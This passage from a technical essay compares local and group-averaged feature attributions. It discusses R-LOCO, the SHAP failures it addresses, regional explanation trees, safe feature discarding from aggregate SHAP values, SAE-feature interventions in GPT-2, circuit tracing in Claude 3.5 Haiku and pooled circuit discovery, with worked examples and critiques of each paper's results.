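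A person also has to work out what each cluster means. SpRAy groups maps that are bright in the same corner, but someone has to open the photographs to see the copyright tag there. Anyone who has read film reviews can recognize "10, 4, 3, /, 2" as pieces of ratings. A cluster of scanner settings in medical images might mean nothing to the person looking at it, and a pattern that nobody can identify will probably go unreported.

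The models in these studies are old (the newest is BERT), and all of them choose from a fixed set of labels or predict a risk. The problem also occurs in newer models. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of such shortcuts in many fields, includes large language models that pick up on patterns in their prompts. Ebert and colleagues expect their approach to extend to generated text if a suitable salience method exists. But each word in a generated answer has its own explanation, so someone would first have to decide which explanations to cluster.

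More recent methods differ from earlier ones mainly in how they describe a group. CFIRE, from 2025, describes each group by a box of feature values, so anyone can check whether a new loan applicant falls inside it. With SpRAy, GAM or the salience lists, a new input needs its own local explanation before it can join a cluster, so the cluster tells the user only how common that explanation is. The box is easier to use but less exact, because it can include records with different local explanations.

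## Group importance as the explanation of a single case: regional methods for tabular data

Amoukou and Brunel (2025) claim in *Regional Explanations* that, for tabular data, a feature's average importance in a well-chosen group can describe one member's prediction better than that member's own SHAP or LIME scores, even though pooling usually loses detail about the single case. Their method, R-LOCO (regional leave out covariates), gives everyone in a group the same explanation.

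### A score for a feature the model did not use

Their main example is a model that switches between two rules depending on the sign of one feature:

$$f(X)=(a_1X_1+a_2X_2)\,\mathbb{1}[X_6<0]+(a_3X_3+a_4X_4)\,\mathbb{1}[X_6>0]$$

When $X_6$ is negative, the output does not depend on $X_3$. A lender's model would work this way if it scored existing customers on their account history and new ones on income and savings.

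SHAP usually gives $X_3$ a score anyway, because it averages the effect of learning $X_3$ over every order in which the features could become known. In half of the orders $X_6$ comes first, which rules out the second rule, so $X_3$ adds nothing. In the other half $X_6$ is still unknown, and the second rule may yet apply. If the features are independent, the result is

$$\phi_3=\tfrac12\cdot P(X_6>0)\cdot a_3\,\big(x_3-E[X_3]\big)$$

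If $X_6$ is positive half the time, $a_3$ is 4 and $X_3$ is 2 above its mean, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 × 2 = 2.

SHAP gives $X_1$, which the model does use, only three-quarters of its effect. Suppose all four coefficients are 4, all means are zero, $X_1$ and $X_3$ are both 2, and $X_2$ and $X_4$ are 0. The output is 8 and the average output is 0. SHAP gives 6 to $X_1$, 2 to $X_3$, and nothing to $X_6$, although $X_6$ determined which rule applied. If $X_1$ were 0.5 instead, it would score 1.5 and rank below the unused $X_3$.

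Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for piecewise linear models in which each piece covers a box of feature values and the features are independent. A Shapley value is then a sum with one term per piece, and the terms for pieces that don't contain the case can be nonzero. They extend the conclusion to neural networks with piecewise linear units, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover these networks because their pieces are generally not boxes.

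They present this as a breach of a basic principle, that a feature should get no importance if it neither influences the output nor depends statistically on features that do. That overstates the result a little, because the theorem defines a feature as globally irrelevant if it plays no part in the boundaries between pieces. $X_3$ meets that definition, yet the model uses it for half the population. SHAP carries importance over from one region to another, but by the same formula it gives exactly zero to a feature that has no coefficient in any piece and no part in the boundaries.

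LIME can fail in a similar way. It fits its regression to altered versions of the case, and if some of these have a positive $X_6$, they follow the other rule and can give $X_3$ a weight. Amoukou and Brunel report such weights for cases with negative $X_6$. But the coefficients they print for this test are zero for both $X_1$ and $X_3$, so either the coefficients are a misprint or the weights have another cause, such as sampling noise. LIME's results also depended on how widely it sampled. On German credit data, halving the neighbourhood's width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients.

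### How R-LOCO explains a case

R-LOCO starts by training one model on all the features and then, for each feature, another model without it. For every case with a known outcome $y$, it records how much predictive fit is lost without feature $j$:

$$\Delta_j(x,y)=V\big(f_0(x),y\big)-V\big(f_{-j}(x),y\big)$$

Here $f_0$ is the full model and $f_{-j}$ is the model trained without feature $j$. For numerical outcomes, the fit $V$ is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the outcome. For class labels, it is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the variance is 1, the full model misses an outcome by 0.1, and the model without income misses it by 0.5, then the loss for income is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24.

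Each case now has a list of losses, one per feature, and R-LOCO clusters the cases by these lists. This groups applicants whose outcomes depend on the same features, rather than applicants with similar feature values. The default algorithm, affinity propagation, sets the number of clusters automatically.

A new applicant has no outcome yet, so R-LOCO can't calculate their losses. It assigns them to the cluster whose members have the most similar feature values and reports that cluster's average loss for each feature.

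Amoukou and Brunel work out the averages for the switching model with all coefficients set to 1 and all features spread evenly between −1 and 1:

| Region | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_5$ | $X_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_6$ negative | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $X_6$ positive | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The unused features get a score of zero, and the switch gets credit. The paper also proves that if a cluster lies entirely inside one region, the scores of features that don't define the boundaries depend only on the rule for that region. The score of $X_6$, which defines the boundary, depends on both rules. If a cluster includes members from another region, the error grows with their share. For example, if a tenth of the negative cluster came from the other region, $X_3$ would get a score of 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.03, instead of zero.

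### Tests on models with known answers

For the first experiments, Amoukou and Brunel built three models for which they knew the features each prediction used. The first is the switching model with coefficients of 1. The second has one switch and includes squares and square roots. The third multiplies pairs of features and has two switches, creating four regions. If a prediction used $k$ features, not counting the switches, they checked how many of these were among a method's top $k$. The table gives the percentage found over 50 runs.

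| Method | Linear rules | Curved rules | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| R-LOCO, clustering by feature values | 89 | 74 | 65 |
| LOCO (one global average) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |
| SHAP | 41 | 30 | 44 |

R-LOCO ranks first among the methods that aren't given the true regions. On the first model, LOCO gets 50% because it gives $X_1$ to $X_4$ equal importance over the whole population, so half of its choices are wrong in any region. On the third model, the gap between R-LOCO and the version given the true regions shows how much the result depends on finding good clusters. Clustering by losses hardly helped there, at 67% against 65% for clustering by feature values.

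The SHAP figure for the first model looks wrong. For a case with negative $X_6$, the exact Shapley values are 0.75 times $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0.25 times $X_3$ and $X_4$, so an unused feature can outrank a used one only if its value is more than three times as far from zero. SHAP should then find about 80% of the used features, compared with 40% for a random ranking of the five features other than the switch. The paper doesn't explain why exact Shapley values would do no better than chance. R-LOCO would still beat a SHAP score of 80%, but by a much smaller margin. The paper's text also gives a range of 30% to 66% for SHAP and LIME, though none of their figures in its table is above 53%.

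The second set of experiments used two real datasets, on diabetes and California house prices, and models built with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For each case, the researchers replaced the features that each method ranked most important with zeros and measured how much the model's error rose. On the diabetes data, R-LOCO beat every other method. On the house prices, it was best for the top three features, and a method based on regional trees was slightly better after that. When they replaced the least important features instead, R-LOCO's choices raised the error least on the house prices.

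This test suits R-LOCO because R-LOCO ranks features by their effect on error, while SHAP divides up the model's output whether or not that output is correct. Replacing values with zeros is also crude. Unless the researchers had rescaled the data, a latitude of zero would place a house on the equator. A win on one test also doesn't settle which method is more faithful, since such tests can disagree, as Shanklin and colleagues showed. Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that interactions between groups of features cause these disagreements.

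### Does the grouping help, or the measure?

Unlike SHAP, R-LOCO measures importance by leaving features out and averages over a group. In the switching model, leaving features out is enough to solve the problem. For any single case with negative $X_6$, the best model without $X_3$ gives the same output as the full model, so the loss for $X_3$ is already zero before any clustering. The experiments don't include these individual losses as a baseline, so they show only that a group average of one measure can beat an individual score of another, not that grouping improves explanations.

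One comparison does keep the measure fixed. On the real data, the researchers also clustered cases by their SHAP values and gave each case its cluster's average. On the diabetes data, this did no better than ordinary SHAP, so averaging alone did not help there. They conclude that SHAP values contain too little information to find useful regions.

Averaging can also remove detail that matters for the case. If $X_6$ is negative, $X_1$ is 0.9 and $X_2$ is 0.01, again with coefficients of 1, the output is 0.91, nearly all of it from $X_1$. The individual losses, before scaling, are 0.81 and 0.0001, and the Shapley values are 0.675 and 0.0075. The regional average gives both features 1/3, which correctly identifies the features in the rule but does not show how much each one contributed here.

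Smaller clusters could restore some of this detail, but R-LOCO forms clusters using losses and assigns new cases using feature values. The losses depend on squares, so cases with $X_1$ near 1 and near −1 belong to the same cluster, in which $X_1$ matters a lot. Another cluster might contain cases with $X_1$ near 0. A new case with $X_1$ at 0.9 is about 0.1 from half of the first cluster and 1.9 from the other half, an average of 1.0, but only 0.9 from the second cluster. If the other features don't distinguish the clusters, R-LOCO places the case in the second one and reports that $X_1$ hardly matters. The rule as printed also compares total distances, although the researchers presumably meant averages. With totals, a cluster of 10 distant cases would receive more new cases than a cluster of 100 close ones.

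Averaging is easier to justify with real outcomes because they involve luck. If an applicant repays a loan against the odds, the model without income may predict this better than the full model, which gives income a negative importance score for that applicant. Averaging over a group mostly cancels out such accidents. This is the best argument for R-LOCO's group scores, but the controlled experiments don't test it because their outcomes contain no noise.

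Using real outcomes also changes what the method explains. Amoukou and Brunel see an advantage in R-LOCO needing only a fixed table of inputs and outputs, without access to the model. But if the outputs are actual repayments, the scores show which features help predict repayment, and the lender's model may rely on different ones. If the outputs are the lender's predictions, the scores come from new models trained to imitate the lender's model.

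Retraining a model without a feature can understate that feature's importance when features overlap. Suppose a lender's model relies on annual income, and the data also contain monthly income. A model trained without annual income can use monthly income just as well, so leaving out either one doesn't reduce performance, and both get a score of zero. *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* describes a related method that uses all near-optimal models instead of a single one. It also builds a neighbourhood around the case being explained rather than assigning the case to a ready-made cluster.

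R-LOCO explains cases faster than SHAP and LIME, but it must be trained first. After 33.5 seconds of training on the house prices, it explained the test cases in 0.03 seconds, compared with 20.7 for SHAP and 34.7 for LIME. A lender that explains thousands of decisions would benefit, but someone with one batch of cases would finish sooner with SHAP.

### What Shapley values divide up

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they are meant to divide the gap between this output and the average output, not to list the features in the active rule. The average includes people to whom the other rule applies. In the example with a score of 2, someone who knows $X_3$ but not $X_6$ should expect an output 4 higher than average, because there is an even chance that the model will add 4 × 2. Learning that $X_6$ is negative removes this 4. SHAP splits the reduction equally between $X_3$ and $X_6$,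 which leaves $X_3$ with a value of 2.

That accounts for the gap consistently, and R-LOCO has no equivalent. Its scores don't add up to the prediction, and they have no sign, so they don't show whether income helped or hurt an applicant. Without signs, clustering can also fail to find the regions. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that outputs $X_2$ when $X_1$ is positive and $-X_2$ when it is negative. The squared losses are the same in both regions, so clustering can't separate them unless the lists also include signed differences.

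But the reply defends the calculation, not the way people usually read it. An existing customer who sees "income: +2" will probably conclude that the lender considered their income, but the model did not use it for this customer. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé and colleagues, 2025) cites classifiers for which exact SHAP scores rank features with no influence on a prediction above the most influential ones. The paper proposes a changed definition that avoids all the known cases. Separately, it suggests changes to existing SHAP software that remove some of its known limitations with almost no effect on performance. Repairing SHAP is therefore an alternative to replacing it. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge that variable importance has no ground truth, because people define it in several ways. Leaving features out is better for showing which features the active rule uses, while SHAP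 is better for explaining why this output differs from the average.

### Regional trees

Explanation methods also contradict each other partly because they share out cancellations differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had run into such contradictions in their daily work. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, trace the disagreement between three common methods to interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another's value.

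Partial dependence measures the average output when only one feature is known, so it ignores interactions. SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved. Permutation importance, in the version they use, compares the output with what it would be on average if the feature took random values from the population, which gives the feature every interaction in full. For the case with $X_1$ and $X_3$ at 2 and coefficients of 4, the methods give these scores:

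| Feature | Partial dependence | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| $X_3$ | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| $X_6$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the comparison includes only cases with negative $X_6$, all three methods give 8 to $X_1$ and 0 to the others. Within that region the model just adds up the effects of its features, so there is no interaction to divide. This stops SHAP from crediting the unused feature, without replacing SHAP. But it also changes the question, because the scores now explain the difference from the region's average. $X_6$ cannot get any credit, so the explanation must include the description of the region.

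Laberge and colleagues find such regions with a decision tree. The tree picks the splits that leave the least interaction between features on each side, whereas an ordinary tree picks splits that separate high outputs from low ones. One measure of interaction is the average squared gap between the model's output and the sum of its single-feature effects. Laberge and colleagues then calculate all explanations separately in each region, using only cases from that region for comparison.

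They tested this on six datasets with random forests and gradient-boosted trees, 60 models in total, and fitted nine trees to each model, with at most three levels of splits. Even random splits reduced disagreement, because outputs vary less within a small region, which makes all the scores smaller. To check that their trees did more than shrink the scores, they also used ordinary regression trees, which shrink them as much as possible. The scores were smallest in the regions these trees produced, but the methods still disagreed more there than in the regions chosen to reduce interaction, so smaller scores alone don't explain the improvement.

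One model predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington. Over the whole dataset, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every tree split first on whether it was a working day. After a further split by time of day, the effect of the hour in the regional explanations peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. For a model predicting who earns more than $50,000, all trees fitted to random forests split first on whether the person was married. Being older lowered the predicted chance of a high income for married people and raised it for unmarried people. A single global score for age would combine these opposite effects, which semi-global pooling is supposed to prevent.

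The regions also have disadvantages. Readers must understand up to eight sets of explanations instead of one. Two nearly identical cases on either side of a boundary can get quite different scores even if the model treats them alike. Laberge and colleagues warn readers not to mistake these jumps for jumps in the model. They also assume that more agreement among the three methods is better. Agreement indicates that little interaction remains, but the methods' shared assumptions could still be wrong for the data.

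One such assumption is that features can vary independently. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) treats dependence between features as a second source of disagreement. Its example is the model $3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4$, where $X_4$ tends to be high when $X_3$ is high. A method that varies the features independently gives $X_4$ an effect of $2x_4$. A method that accounts for the dependence adds the expected value of $X_3$ given $X_4$, since a high $X_4$ suggests a high $X_3$. Splitting the data by $X_3$ removes this difference, and splitting by $X_2$ removes the interaction. GRANITE can choose splits to reduce either source of disagreement.

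### What a near-zero average permits

SHAP mixes feature values from different people, which also affects its global use. Researchers often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. But Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a model's output can depend on a feature even when that feature's average is exactly zero.

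Their counterexample is a function of two features whose data all lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, although the function clearly varies with that feature. The calculation combines the first feature of one data point with the second feature of another, which produces points off the ring. They could choose the function's values at those points to make the first feature's SHAP values on the ring zero.

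In a smaller invented example, two features can each be low, normal or high. In every row of the data, exactly one of them is abnormal (low or high), and the four possible combinations are equally common. The model outputs 10 if feature 1 is high, −10 if it is low, and 0 if it is normal. When both features are abnormal, which never happens in the data, the model instead outputs −30 if feature 1 is high and 30 if it is low.

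When feature 1 is high, the output is 10 if feature 2 is normal and −30 if it is abnormal. Consider a case where feature 1 is high and feature 2 is normal. If only feature 1 is known, SHAP fills in feature 2 from the data, where it is normal half the time, so learning feature 1 first lowers the expected output from 0 to −10. If feature 2 is already known, learning feature 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 10. The two effects cancel, so feature 1 gets a score of zero. The same happens for every case in the data, so feature 1's average score is also zero and it looks safe to discard, although it alone determines the output.

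The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before calculating and averaging the SHAP values. The shuffled table includes the combinations of feature values that SHAP uses internally. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled rows have two abnormal features and SHAP values of −20 or 20 for feature 1, so the average absolute value rises from 0 to 5.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for all such combinations, the model doesn't depend on the feature there, and one can discard it. A SHAP value is a weighted average of expected outputs with the feature known, minus a weighted average with it unknown. The second average doesn't depend on the feature, so if the difference is always zero, the first doesn't either. The main step of the proof is to recover the model from the first average without reintroducing the feature, which shows that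 the model doesn't depend on it.

For averages that are only close to zero, the guarantee is weaker. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and the average over the shuffled data is at most $\epsilon$, then some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

$$E_{\text{shuffled}}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]<d^2\epsilon$$

With 10 features and an average of 0.0001, the mean squared error is below 0.01, a typical error of less than 0.1. The bound soon becomes useless with more features. A function that always outputs 0.5 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with 20 features the bound is informative only if the average is below 0.000625. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for its sampling error.

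The error in this bound is an average over shuffled data, in which real combinations of features may be rare. If two features always share the same value, and that value is equally likely to be any of 100, only 1% of shuffled pairs match a real combination. The squared error on real cases could then be up to 100 times the shuffled average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that there are better methods for selecting features, and they offer the shuffle as a correction for people who use SHAP averages anyway.

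Even a correctly calculated average is weak evidence of how much a feature matters for one person. If a feature's average absolute score is 0.001, up to 1% of cases can still have absolute scores of 0.10 or more. In a credit model, past bankruptcy could have an average this low only because few applicants have one, and discarding the feature could change the decision for those applicants.

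## Testing averaged attributions by intervention inside a language model

Deleting words from a text leaves gaps that may themselves affect the prediction. Researchers can instead leave the text unchanged, switch off one part of a language model's computation and measure the change in the output. They can then compare this change with that part's local attribution for the text and with its average attribution over many texts.

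The parts are often sparse features. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, and each number usually helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the list as a combination of a few active features out of thousands, and to rebuild the list from them. Many features match something a person can name, such as a sport or an acronym. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which shows when it is active but not how it affects the output. To test its effect, they can set its activation to zero, rebuild the list and run the model's remaining layers on the result.

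Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They ran it on single sentences from film reviews and split its state at layer 7, at the last token of each sentence, into 32,768 features. They then trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive sentences from negative ones using only these features. The linear probe could use all of them and classified 76% of validation sentences correctly. A small neural network (MLP) classified 74% correctly using the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of validation sentences.

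SHAP gave every feature a local score for each sentence. A feature's averaged score is the mean of its signed local scores over 2,000 sentences. For each of 100 of these sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed selected the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest averaged scores, ignoring sign. They switched off these features one at a time and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

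### Features that are absent from the sentence

They compared scores and effects by rank correlation, which is 1 if the features are in the same order by both, −1 if the two orders are opposite, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. For importance they compared only the sizes of the scores and effects, and for direction they kept the signs. The table gives the mean correlation over the 100 sentences.

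| Probe | Candidates | Comparison | Local scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | all | importance | 0.414 | −0.269 |
| Linear | active only | importance | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| MLP | all | importance | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| MLP | active only | importance | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Linear | all | direction | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear | active only | direction | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| MLP | all | direction | 0.102 | −0.239 |
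| MLP | active only | direction | 0.094 | −0.438 |

When all candidate features were included, the local scores ranked effect sizes better than the averaged scores in all 100 sentences. This advantage disappeared when only features active in the sentence were included. The averaged scores were then clearly better for the MLP probe and slightly better for the linear probe, though the difference for the linear probe could be chance (p = 0.066).

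The control matters because switching off an inactive feature does nothing. On average, only about 23 of the 116 features are active in a sentence, so a list pooled over many sentences will include features that a given sentence lacks. In this invented example, the averaged scores rank the three active features perfectly:

| Feature | Averaged score | Active in this sentence | Effect of switching it off |
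|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | no | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | no | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | yes | 0.4 |
| D | 0.3 | yes | 0.2 |
| E | 0.2 | yes | 0.1 |

The rank correlation is −0.56 over all five features because the two highest scores belong to features with no effect. It is 1 over the three active features. Local scores mostly avoid this drop in correlation because they depend on how active a feature is in the sentence. The comparison of grouped and global word lists for the chatbot detector had no such control.

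The control does not make the averaged list a good explanation of the sentence, because A and B are still at the top and neither contributes anything here. Crossing out the inactive features easily fixes this, and for the MLP probe the remaining list was a better guide to effect sizes than the sentence's own SHAP scores.

Two further checks complicate this a little. The share of candidate features that were active explained only 2% of the variation in the gap between sentences for the linear probe, and 8% for the MLP probe. This is compatible with the control, since a roughly constant share of inactive features could lower the averaged scores' correlation in every sentence without explaining why the gap varies. Local scores also remained weakly correlated with effect size (0.184 and 0.150) after the researchers adjusted for how strongly each feature was active, so they contain slightly more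 information than which features are active.

### Why the averaged scores lost their sign

The results for direction were the opposite. Among active features, the local scores had a weak positive correlation with the signed effects, while the averaged scores had a negative one. A pooled list can therefore identify the features that matter but misrepresent whether they favour a positive or a negative review. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that importance and direction need separate tests, and that averaging destroys information about direction.

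The first conclusion seems sound, but the second may be mostly a result of how they averaged. For the linear probe, they give a formula that amounts to

$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the averaged score of feature $j$, $w_j$ is its weight in the probe, $\bar x_j$ is its mean activation over the 2,000 sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its mean over the 100 background sentences that SHAP uses for comparison. Both sets of sentences are samples from the same collection of reviews, so their means should differ only by chance.

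Suppose a feature has a weight of 1 and an activation of 2 in a tenth of all sentences, so its mean is 0.2. Its SHAP score is 1.8 in the sentences where it is active and −0.2 in the rest, and these scores average to zero. If a background of 100 sentences includes 12 with the feature instead of 10, the averaged score is −0.04. If it includes 8, the averaged score is +0.04. The feature favours positive reviews in both cases, but the sign of its averaged score depends on which sentences were sampled for the background.

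The problem extends beyond linear probes. A SHAP score that compares sentence A with sentence B is the negative of the score that compares B with A, so signed scores cancel whenever the sentences and the background come from the same population. Ranking features by the size of their averaged scores can still pick out influential ones, because the chance difference between the two means tends to be larger for features whose activation varies a lot, and the formula multiplies that difference by the weight. This would explain why the averaged scores did well on importance and badly on direction.

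Random signs could still produce correlations of −0.311 and −0.438, rather than values near zero, because the researchers used the same averaged scores for all 100 sentences. Common features are active in many of those sentences, so a chance error in the scores can recur across them. The p-values for direction are tiny, but they are calculated as if the sentences were independent. Repeating the analysis with several backgrounds would show whether the negative correlations are stable.

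Another result from the same study suggests that a global list can indicate the direction of features' effects. The linear probe's weights are also a global explanation, because they are the same for every sentence. The researchers increased the activation of each of the 116 features at the last token and measured the average effect. The probe's weights had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects, while the averaged SHAP scores had −0.054. The 100-sentence comparison did not include the weights, but they might have matched the local scores there, because a local score has the same sign as the weight whenever the feature is more active than average.

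### What the weak correlations can support

Even the best correlations in the 100-sentence comparison are modest. SHAP explains the probe, while the intervention changes GPT-2. The SHAP calculation is exact for a linear probe, so errors in describing the probe can't explain the low correlations. The probe may instead rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately because they wanted to know which features matter in the language model. Measuring each feature's effect on the probe's output as well would have shown whether this mismatch explains the low correlations.

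The scores also describe only the last token, while the researchers' main interventions apply at every token. A feature that is inactive at the end of a sentence may be active earlier and still affect the output, so the control may leave out some features that mattered.

Most of the study's other associations did not remain significant after correction for the number of tests. In the test on 116 features, four of eight results for the linear probe and two of seven for the MLP probe remained significant. Three of the four linear-probe results are effectively one, because SHAP and two gradient-based methods give identical scores for a linear probe. The researchers also repeated the test ten times with 20 randomly chosen features, and none of the 150 results remained significant after correction. On the MLP probe, the three attribution methods agreed fairly well with each other (0.42 to 0.80)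 but much less with the measured effects, so agreement between methods would have been a poor substitute for the intervention. These results come from one layer of one small, old model on one task.

### Sentences with a known change

A low correlation could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect a good explanation. To check, Xie and Al-Moubayed made pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. In 100 pairs, they deleted the only sentiment word. In another 100, they added a short clause, such as "it was wonderful," to a sentence without sentiment words.

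They then tested whether the scores could identify the features whose activation had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Edit | Output moved the right way | Local SHAP | Averaged SHAP | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment clause added | 70% | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
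| Sentiment word deleted | 77% | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

The output responded correctly to deletions slightly more often than to insertions, but the scores were nearly useless for finding the features behind the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence.

The design may also have made deletions harder. The added clause puts the sentiment word right before the final full stop, where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. The scores also appear to describe the edited sentence, in which features that responded to the deleted word may no longer be active. Scoring the original sentence might have revealed them.

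The tie at 0.792 is surprising because averaged scores are the same for every sentence, whatever word is inserted. But the inserted clauses differ only in that word, so mostly the same features probably change each time, and a fixed list that ranks those features highly will do well. Local scores were slightly better at predicting how much each feature contributed to the insertion's effect (0.536 against 0.458).

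### Connections that no prompt uses

A list of separate scores does not show how features influence one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew a graph of these influences for one prompt at a time and then looked for connections that hold across prompts. They worked with an 18-layer model and with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Their features come from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but approximates what part of the model computes instead of reconstructing the model's state.

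On a single prompt, a connection's strength is the first feature's activation times a weight. For "36+59=", the graph showed one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 produced 91, which fits the explanation less well, since 6 + 6 would give 92.

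Part of the weight between two features does not depend on the prompt, so in principle one can read a global map of the model directly from these weights. In practice, Ameisen and colleagues found many large weights between features that are never active together. They call this interference. Such a connection looks strong on the map but never affects an output, much like the absent features at the top of the averaged list. One remedy weights each connection by how active the features are together:

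$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{ij}=\frac{E[a_j a_i]}{E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

$V_{ij}$ is the fixed weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations. If the weight is 2 but the features are never active together, the result is zero. If the weight is 0.5 and feature $i$ has an activation of 3 whenever feature $j$ is active, the result is 1.5. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the reweighted list contained many more connections that made sense. But reweighting also moved some extremely small weights to the top of the list, so it does more than remove interference.

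The other remedy is to pool over a narrow set of prompts. For Haiku, the researchers kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. Most connections in the resulting map were interpretable. For example, features for 6 + 9 promoted answers that end in 5, whatever the tens digits were, which generalised the pattern in the graph for 36 + 59. Addition is unusually favourable because the researchers could check what each feature does on every problem. Outside such narrow areas, they found most global connections hard to understand.

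Counting only features that are active together can omit connections that may be decisive. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the product $a_j a_i$ is always zero, and the connection disappears from the map. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a set of "can't answer" features, which helps determine whether the model attempts an answer. The active-only control in the SHAP study has the same weakness. If a sentence gets its output partly because some feature is off, switching that feature off changes nothing, so the test would have to switch it on.

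Pooling also assumes that the same feature plays the same role in different prompts, but features can be too specific for this to hold. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Averaging by feature would have split one shared function among many entries, so they grouped related features by hand, which took a lot of work and probably lost information.

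### One circuit for two tasks

Other researchers pool from the start when they look for a circuit, a small part of the model that can carry out a task by itself. The usual method treats the model as a network of components, such as attention heads (which move information between tokens), joined by edges. It scores every edge on every prompt, averages the scores over the dataset and keeps the highest-ranked edges.

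Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether this produces a single mechanism. They measured how well a circuit $C$ preserves the behaviour of the full model $G$:

$$f(C,G)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for a wrong one, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the whole circuit disabled. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and prompts that ask which object is in a certain box, and built circuits from the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

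| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit fails on the other's task, but the pooled circuit does well on both because averaging has largely put the two mechanisms side by side. Of the pooled circuit's edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. The pooled circuit is a misleading explanation of a single addition problem because 57% of its edges are not in the addition circuit. The standard score does not detect this, since it measures only whether the edges suffice.

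Real studies seldom mix tasks on purpose, so Rai and colleagues also varied the prompts within single tasks, changing the number of people mentioned, the grammar or the type of names. They checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on a second variant about as well as the second variant's own circuit. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In the box task on Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts about the first object scored 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

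The 86 one-way pairs are hard to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. Edges overlapped about as much in these pairs as in the pairs that transferred both ways (median 0.55 against 0.54). Pooling did no visible harm in some tasks. For example, all nine pairs transferred in both directions when the task was to continue a repeated sequence.

Their remedy is to cluster the prompts by their edge scores before averaging, then find a circuit for each cluster. The same approach revealed the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag. The resulting circuits worked better on some sets of prompts than on others. Because the clusters are chosen for their different edge scores, their circuits are almost certain to differ somewhat. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, not as established ones.

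Tracing a separate circuit for every prompt avoids averaging. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start from an attention head that attends to a particular token. They split the information reaching the head into signals from earlier components, and remove the most important signals until the head stops attending to that token. They repeat this for earlier heads. Their prompts are sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

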